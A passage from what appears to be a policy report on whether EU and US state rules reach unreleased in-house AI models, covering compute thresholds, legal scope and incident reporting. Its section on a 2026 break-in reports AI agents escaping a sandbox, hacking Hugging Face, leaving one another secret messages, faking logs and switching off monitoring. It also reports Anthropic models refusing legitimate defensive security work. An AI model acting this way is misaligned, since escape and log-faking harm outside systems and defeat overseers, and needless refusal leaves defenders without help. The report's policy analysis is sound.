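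Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This condition applies to internal use too, whereas the state laws mostly leave that decision to the company's own framework. But the company still decides what counts as acceptable, because Measure 4.1 lets it define its own risk levels and criteria. Kwon and Casper think companies could use this freedom to treat their own offices as a lower-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards.

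*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Code's appendix includes the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. This ability, which the state laws don't list, could let a company extend a hidden lead. If the Act covers internal models, signatories will have to test them for it.

### The Model Report

Companies give the most detailed information in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report contains evaluation results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.1, it must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company that had used a model to write training code for its successor would have to include that. The report must also describe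 the versions the company sells or uses, and how their risks and safeguards differ, so it should include an internal version that lacks the public version's filters.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to give a high-level description of the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. If it plans to improve the model it is about to sell with the help of a stronger one that only its researchers can use, the AI Office might learn about the stronger model from the report on the weaker one. But a "high-level" description might mention only "internal AI systems", without naming the stronger model or describing its abilities.

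The AI Office gets all this information late, because Commitment 7 links the Model Report to placing the model on the market. Until then, as Kwon and Casper note, the Office mainly has the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes procedures in general terms, much like the frameworks that the US states require.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report when the model's capabilities or circumstances change enough to undermine the case for its safety. New tools or more computing power during use could have this effect, though the company judges whether a change is "material".

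Commitment 9, on serious incidents, covers a model's whole lifecycle, including the period before it is placed on the market. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The European Commission counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious cybersecurity breach, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. An incident report could therefore be the AI Office's first detailed account of an unreleased model.

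The table shows which duties wait for market placement. It assumes that the Act covers the model in the first place.

| Duty | What the authorities receive | Does it wait for market placement? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Estimated training computing and how the company calculated it | No; it can fall due before training starts |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Measure 1.2) | Nothing automatically; the results go into the Model Report | No |
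| Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1) | A general description of the company's procedures | No |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Capabilities, test results, uses, versions and safeguards | Yes |
| Updated Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Material changes since the last report | Yes, because it revises an existing report |
| Serious-incident report (Commitment 9) | An account of the incident and the model's part in it | No |

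### Does using a model in-house place it on the market?

Whether anything in the table applies to a model that a company never intends to sell depends on the scope of the Act. The scope is hard to determine because the Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained component, and a system, which is a working tool built around one or more models, such as a coding assistant with an interface and access to files.

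Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which seems to describe internal deployment. For general-purpose *models*, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. On a plain reading, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market.

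IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrower view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. It relies partly on Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also cites Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

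The case that the Act covers models used only inside a company rests on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo argues that a model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, such as writing code or running experiments, and that these make it part of a system. On this argument, when staff in the EU start using the system, the company has put it into service for its own use and so has placed the model on the market, even though no customer can buy it.

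The European Commission's AI Act help desk supports one step in this argument by advising that an AI agent will typically count as an AI system, because agents usually have some form of interface. Many of the unreleased models that matter most to the balance of power work as agents.

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for in-house work that is "not essential" to the products or services it offers others, provided that people's rights are unaffected. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines list, as an example of placing a model on the market, internal use that *is* essential to such a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading but quotes only the words about internal processes, leaving out the conditions that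 narrow it.

Much therefore depends on what "essential" means. Suppose an internal model writes most of the code for a company's next chatbot. The company could say that its engineers would have built the chatbot anyway, only more slowly. The AI Office could reply that the product as it exists depended on the model. Kwon and Casper report that Amodei has said AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. The more a company depends on such a model, the harder it is to call the model inessential. A model that does pure mathematics for a few researchers would be easier to exclude.

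The exception for people's rights could cover other models. If a social media company used an unreleased model to analyse its users' private behaviour and decide what to show them, the model might affect their rights even if it were not essential to the service.

Companies may also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built specifically for scientific research and development and used for that "sole purpose". Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which has lighter rules for scientific research on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive them so that they can study deception, but not a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

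He admits the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models work may later improve a commercial product. Still, a general-purpose model that a company uses for many jobs would hardly have science as its "sole purpose".

"Own use" must also take place "in the Union", and Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret that. A company that let only its staff in San Francisco use a model could argue that the use took place outside the Union. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, so the Act might apply if the company sent the model's research results to a Paris office. But that provision concerns systems, so the AI Office would still have to show that the duties for models also applied.

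The argument for coverage is strongest when employees in Europe use an internal agent to build products. In that case, the exception in Recital 97 helps the AI Office, because exempting some internal uses would be unnecessary if the Act covered none. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and a company could argue that this one gives "placing on the market" too broad a meaning. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

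### What the AI Office can do

The guidelines don't settle the matter, because they aren't binding on companies, they call for case-by-case assessment, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The AI Office encourages companies to cooperate informally while they are training their models, and expects those with the most advanced models to report "proactively". This could give the Office more information than the formal notice does, but only from companies willing to provide it.

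Companies have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though they have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for failing to notify it of a model, and it may reduce a fine if the company follows the Code.

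These powers are considerably stronger than the US states' powers to collect summaries, but they suit released models better than internal ones. The Commission's power to order a product's withdrawal has no use against a model that was never on sale, so officials would have to rely on orders to reduce the risk. They also need a reason to ask about a model. If a company decides that the Act doesn't cover its internal model and sends no notice, the AI Office may never know there is anything to investigate.

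### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system does. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that most of these systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's new powers over those models still began on 2 August 2026. The two-week notice in Article 52 is also unchanged, since the Commission's online version of the Act marks amended passages and shows none in that article.

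The amendments also did not end the dispute over internal models, which became more pressing that summer after an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules might not cover that model. In September, Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the Act.

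## Which unreleased models do the rules miss?

In-house models can fall outside the rules in the United States as well as in Europe. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks would treat a model that never left the company: the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found that in all four, the scope is unclear, the checkpoints are fixed even though models keep changing, and regulators lack the information they need to start asking questions.

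Their evidence is the wording of the rules, which shows what a company could leave out but not whether any company has done so. New York amended its Act in March, after they wrote, but kept the provisions they criticise.

### Which internal uses count

The scope problem is clearest in the federal bill, which would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would bar companies that don't comply from deploying their models, but it defines deploying as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would therefore have no effect on a model the company never meant to release.

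The California and New York rules call for a review of a company's risk assessments when it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines that word. Kwon and Casper point out that it could depend on how long people use the model, how much work it does, how many other systems it connects to or how far the company relies on its output. One company might count use as extensive when half its engineers use a model every day, and another when the model can change important code without a person's approval. A model that three researchers run day and night to design experiments could meet neither standard.

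The vagueness probably matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but in California's statute the word limits only that review. It doesn't limit the duty to describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, or the duty to send the state summaries of its assessments. A generous reading of "extensively" therefore gives a company a reason to put off only its own review, though the delay may leave it with less to summarise.

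A clearer definition would be hard to write, because the same work can be both research and operation. A model that writes training code for its successor is doing useful work for the company and is also part of an experiment. A broad research exemption lets companies relabel their operations as research, while one that is too narrow makes scientists file paperwork for ordinary experiments.

### Changes too small to report

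Most product regulation is written for finished products, which an inspector can assess once and check again later. Companies usually keep a released AI model fairly stable because customers build software around it. Nobody outside the company depends on an internal model, so its developers can retrain it whenever they like.

In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February, its engineers fine-tune the model daily, connect it to new tools and change how staff work with it. By March the model may be much more capable than the version the company assessed, yet the company may have had no duty to disclose anything. California and New York require a company to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosure, but the company writes those criteria itself and can treat each day's change as too small to require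 disclosure.

Suppose each daily change raises the model's score on a test of hacking skill by 1%, and the company counts only a jump of 5% or more as material. After 60 days the score would be about 1.8 times as high (1.01⁶⁰), without a single reportable change. If the company compared each new version with the last one it assessed instead of with the previous day's, the gain would reach the 5% limit on the fifth day, but neither state requires that comparison.

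The quarterly summary should include the changes within about three months if the company has reassessed the model by then. But the model may already have changed again when the summary comes out. Engineers can also copy an assessed model and adapt the copies for different jobs, so one entry in a summary could represent a dozen models with different abilities.

As written, Europe's Code of Practice handles this better because it links new evaluations to changes in the model, but it also lets the company judge each small change separately.

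### Asking about a model nobody has mentioned

A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, checks whether the company has complied and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that the regulator cannot get past the first step with an internal model. Officials need to know how much computing went into the model, what it can do or how the company uses it before they can establish that the law covers it, but they have no power to demand those facts until they have done so.

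Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could ask for a model's code and weights, which is far more than any state receives, but only if it already knew which company to ask. According to Kwon and Casper, a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of its duty to take part, and officials would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

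A rule can alert officials to an unreleased model by requiring the company to come forward first. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois will identify which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about. The EU's advance notice gives officials a reason to ask about a particular model, but only if the company accepts that the AI Act applies to it.

In all these cases, the company is the first to decide whether the rules cover it, and under the state laws it starts from a number that outsiders rarely see.

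### Counting to 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, fell below the states' threshold of 10^26 training operations.

Those models fall outside the laws only if Kaplan's figure covers the same training stages as SB 53's total. That total includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a figure for the original run alone would not have settled the question. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified on the social network X that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages, according to *backslashN's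 Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If so, the two counts roughly agree, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not legally frontier models.

The figure describes most released models, so it doesn't show whether any unreleased model took more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's charts also include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

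Continued training can also move a model above the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve a private copy. The released version stays below the threshold, while the private copy reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model. The company would have to keep a running total of operations to notice.

According to the National Law Review, one model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well still be one. But most of the duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. A company could be on every state's list, send its summaries on time and lawfully leave out a highly capable model that it trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

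Outsiders have trouble judging which models the rules miss. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that the original training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought several of them were probably below the threshold, though he still expected the larger Fable models to be above it. AI companies usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would have some downside for the company, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

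A company can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, notes that distillation can produce strong abilities with a fraction of the computing, and that SB 53 does not address it. The 2025 text of New York's Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, before the amendments brought the Act into line with California's.

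### How fast the threshold loses its meaning

A fixed threshold covers less and less as training methods improve, because each year a company needs less computing to reach the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If some level of ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C(t) = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ*

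At this rate, an ability that took exactly 10^26 operations on the day Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. By Kaplan's disclosure, some fourteen months after the signing, it would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25.

The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Ho and colleagues checked their estimate directly by finding newer models that matched older ones with less computing. The yearly savings they found ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they had few examples and considered the method quite unreliable.

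The table starts with a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations and applies several rates of decline to that number. The last column gives the time until the same ability takes only 10^25, the EU's threshold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
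| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

But companies have also been using more computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about five times a year for the models that use the most. Orrick therefore expected more models to cross the threshold over time, and the largest may well do so. The models that drop out of coverage would then be smaller ones that match what only the largest could do a year or two earlier. A company that quietly catches up with last year's best model may be dangerous, but it has little power over rivals who are already ahead. Kaplan's disclosure is more troubling for the balance of power, because some of the models below the threshold were themselves advancing the frontier.

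Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. He also said the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. A threshold of 10^25 would immediately cover more Claude models, but if training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would be as outdated in 15 months as 10^26 is now. The states would have to keep lowering it, and in California each change needs a vote of the Legislature.

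### Other ways to decide which models count

According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider three criteria when it recommends new definitions: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computing threshold does well on the first two, but it does badly on the third as long as companies keep their computing totals secret.

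Capability tests would catch an efficient model however little computing went into it. A company might have to report any model that scored above a set level on tests of hacking or AI research. This suits the balance of power better than a computing threshold, since other people need to know what a model can do. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and a company could train a model to perform differently on the test. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. The European Commission can combine the two methods by designating models below its computing threshold, but officials still need some way to learn about those models.

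Kwon and Casper also consider triggers based on what a model does inside the company, such as work the company relies on, access to sensitive infrastructure or operation with reduced safeguards. These would bring in a cheaply trained research agent that could start training runs, but they would depend on the company's own description of its internal affairs. A trigger based on the total computing a company uses to run a model would be easier to check from usage records. It would catch models that thousands of employees use all day, including some that only sort documents, but it could miss a very capable model that a chief executive and two colleagues consult now and then, which matters more to anyone worried about a small group seizing power.

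Spending is easier to audit than a model's ability. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a rule would close a gap left by the $500 million revenue test. A company that raises billions from investors and sells nothing has little revenue, however strong its models, so it would escape the heavier duties, including the internal-use summaries, even though all its most advanced models are unreleased. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position.

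A spending limit for each model would become outdated even faster than a computing threshold, because chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys rises by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of 7.8 each year, so a $100 million model would cost about $13 million a year later and less than $5 million after a year and a half. A per-model limit would also require accountants to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre or a failed experiment belongs to one model. Michigan's $100 million test for a company's total annual spending would stay useful for longer, since leading companies keep spending on new models.

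The remaining option is to cover a company as a whole. A developer with large enough revenue or spending would have to report on its most capable internal models, including those trained with little computing. A government report released in November 2026 goes further and recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

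### What a narrow rule protects

The usual argument for a narrow rule is that it leaves ordinary research alone. A university group that trains a small model to study deception poses little danger and has no compliance department. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but they warn that a vague test with many parts would discourage innovation because developers could not tell whether it covered them. The Reason Foundation adds that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, companies would face different rules in each one.

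Scarce evidence is also a reason to start small. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 was a way to gather evidence about AI risks before writing stricter rules. That is a good reason to keep duties modest, but not to leave out some of the strongest models, which would supply the most useful evidence.

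The revenue test already provides most of the protection for small developers. California legislators added it to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the states lowered the computing threshold only for companies above that revenue, as Anthropic proposes, the university group's obligations would not change. Lowering it for everyone could subject the group to the requirements for incident reports and transparency reports, which apply to frontier developers of any size.

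Research inside the large companies is harder to exempt from reporting. Their scientists train many experimental models, most of them weak, and a report on each one would overwhelm a small state office. A state could instead require a report only when an internal model clearly outperformed everything the company had released. The company would have to run the same tests on its internal and released models, which raises measurement problems, but it would not have to report routine experiments. Whether a report was required would also depend on the size of the gap between the company and everyone else, which a threshold based on a fixed number of operations cannot reflect.

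## What did the laws reveal when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing, chiefly an internal-only research model, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out on their own. California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months, so the break-in was an early test of whether anyone would learn about a dangerous internal model through the law's reporting rules.

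### How the facts came out

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help from OpenAI. Anthropic's models refused much of the defensive work because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

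On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know which model powered the agent, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* recounts. SB 53 did not require this announcement, because it puts duties on AI developers, not on their victims. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but a week later it was still unclear whether the intruder had taken any customer data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

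OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Forlini relays a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, and that its employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An incident-reporting law can't help much in that situation, because the deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on 19 July and California's law had required a report, the 15-day deadline would have been 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 22 July.

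OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, well before California's deadline would have expired. It said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Most people outside the company presumably first learned then that the stronger model existed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that other models were also involved. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public did.

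A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI described the stronger model as "an internal-only prototype" that it had never intended to release. It had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its researchers' access. The new description matters legally because a "pre-release" model would get a public transparency report when it went on sale, but no state law would ever have required one for this prototype. Whether EU law covered the prototype depends on the disputed meaning of placing a model on the market. OpenAI added that its models had broken into four accounts on the services of four other companies, which it did not name.

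The fullest account came in late August, when OpenAI published its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent report. The public learned much more from these about what the models did than about what the company knew. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

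None of these announcements came from a report required by SB 53. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and chose to disclose it, and OpenAI then chose what to add and how much to show outside researchers.

### Why the incident fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

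| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No; nobody was physically hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No; the known damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was physically hurt |
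| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The last clause is the only one that does not require harm, but an incident must meet every part of it.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The independent report in August included evidence that they had: some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke more than two weeks before that evidence came out. When Mission Local asked again in September, the emergency office defended the law's narrow scope and gave no sign of reconsidering.

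KQED interpreted SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because "this behaviour" in the statute refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI's test was meant to measure the models' hacking skills on set tasks.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused no injuries and limited financial loss, which is far from a disaster with mass casualties. But the clause concerns risk, not damage. The statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control as catastrophic dangers, and this incident involved both on a small scale. A lawyer could argue either side, which makes the requirement a poor basis for a reporting duty when the company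 itself must first decide whether it applies.

In that remark, Snow did not say which requirement the incident failed to meet. The incident may also have fallen outside the rules because of the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. If the prototype was trained with less computing than that, it was not legally a frontier model, and none of the four clauses could apply to it. For the incident to be exempt on this ground, GPT-5.6 Sol and any other model that took part would also have to fall below the threshold.

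Arnold and Llerena also find the definition circular. Officials often need details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, but a report containing those details is due only if it did. Even if the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable, California would have learned little, because an incident report needs only a few basic facts. OpenAI's voluntary announcements contained far more.

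### How Wiener, the governor's side and OpenAI responded

Senator Scott Wiener at first defended his law, telling KQED in July that it was meaningful but the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it had several ways of triggering a duty to report. By then Wiener was running for Congress with AI safety as one of his themes.

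Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047's mandatory audits could have led companies to prevent such losses of control. That is plausible, since OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks before the attack and an auditor might have asked about it. But the audits would have been annual, and one might not have happened at the right time or looked at the right tests.

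Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the governor had signed SB 53 to deal with frontier AI and that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed. The emergency office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A small office has reason to avoid a flood of minor reports, but OpenAI itself had called this incident "unprecedented".

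OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

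### The incidents that followed

On 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Owners of other computer systems could use this warning because it came before anyone had reported an attack by Astra, but OpenAI chose when to give it.

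Journalists uncovered some of what OpenAI had not announced. In September, Reuters linked the company to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, cites BBC and New York Times reports from later in September that OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health database and had tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

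In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI has since created its own framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which its agents act against its instructions or goals. This voluntary framework may well lead OpenAI to disclose incidents that SB 53 does not cover. However, SB 53 requires a company to follow only its published frontier AI framework, so the state could not use that law to enforce the new promises unless OpenAI added them to that document.

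### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California kept looking into the break-in after the emergency office's finding. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers from the company.

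A subpoena is a legal order to hand over information, so California Attorney General Bonta did not have to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is probably the most important fact the investigation has made public. It suggests that the incidents in the news were a small fraction of the total, though it doesn't show how serious the others were.

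Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Under the competition law, he argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls on its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Under the nuisance law, he argues that the tests endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. Neither argument depends on whether OpenAI owed the state a report under SB 53.

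He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, and impose civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered changes would probably matter much more than the penalties.

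OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office.

A nonprofit law group had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the break-in, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group alleges the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The state's case was at an early stage in late November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had yet tested them. If the case proceeds, OpenAI may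 have to hand over internal records that no disclosure law has required, but only long after the attack.

### What California may already have known

SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use could have alerted the state before July. A company on the usual three-month schedule from January would have owed about two by early July. The public does not know whether OpenAI sent any, or whether one mentioned the prototype. OpenAI may have built the prototype too late to include it, or may not have assessed the risks of using it internally.

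If a summary described the prototype's hacking ability, a few officials knew about the danger, but the law gave them no clear way to warn Hugging Face. If no summary mentioned it, the only regular report that covers models a company never releases failed to disclose that this one could break into other companies.

This incident also cannot show how often similar ones stay hidden. Hugging Face is an AI company with the skills to detect the intrusion, reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and publish what it found. A small business or a local library might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI says it learned what its models had done only after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

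## What stronger disclosure has been proposed?

For about fifteen months, the United States had a federal rule that covered models long before their release. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs, including planned ones, of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The order also required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results, as MeriTalk's *House Bill Looks to Make AI Models More Transparent* notes. Companies had to report even on models they never meant to sell. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office. He could end the requirement alone because Congress had never written it into a statute.

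Researchers, campaigners and eventually OpenAI have since proposed other rules. Most would require companies to disclose more about what a model does and who oversees it than the executive order or the state laws do.

### A system card before the first use

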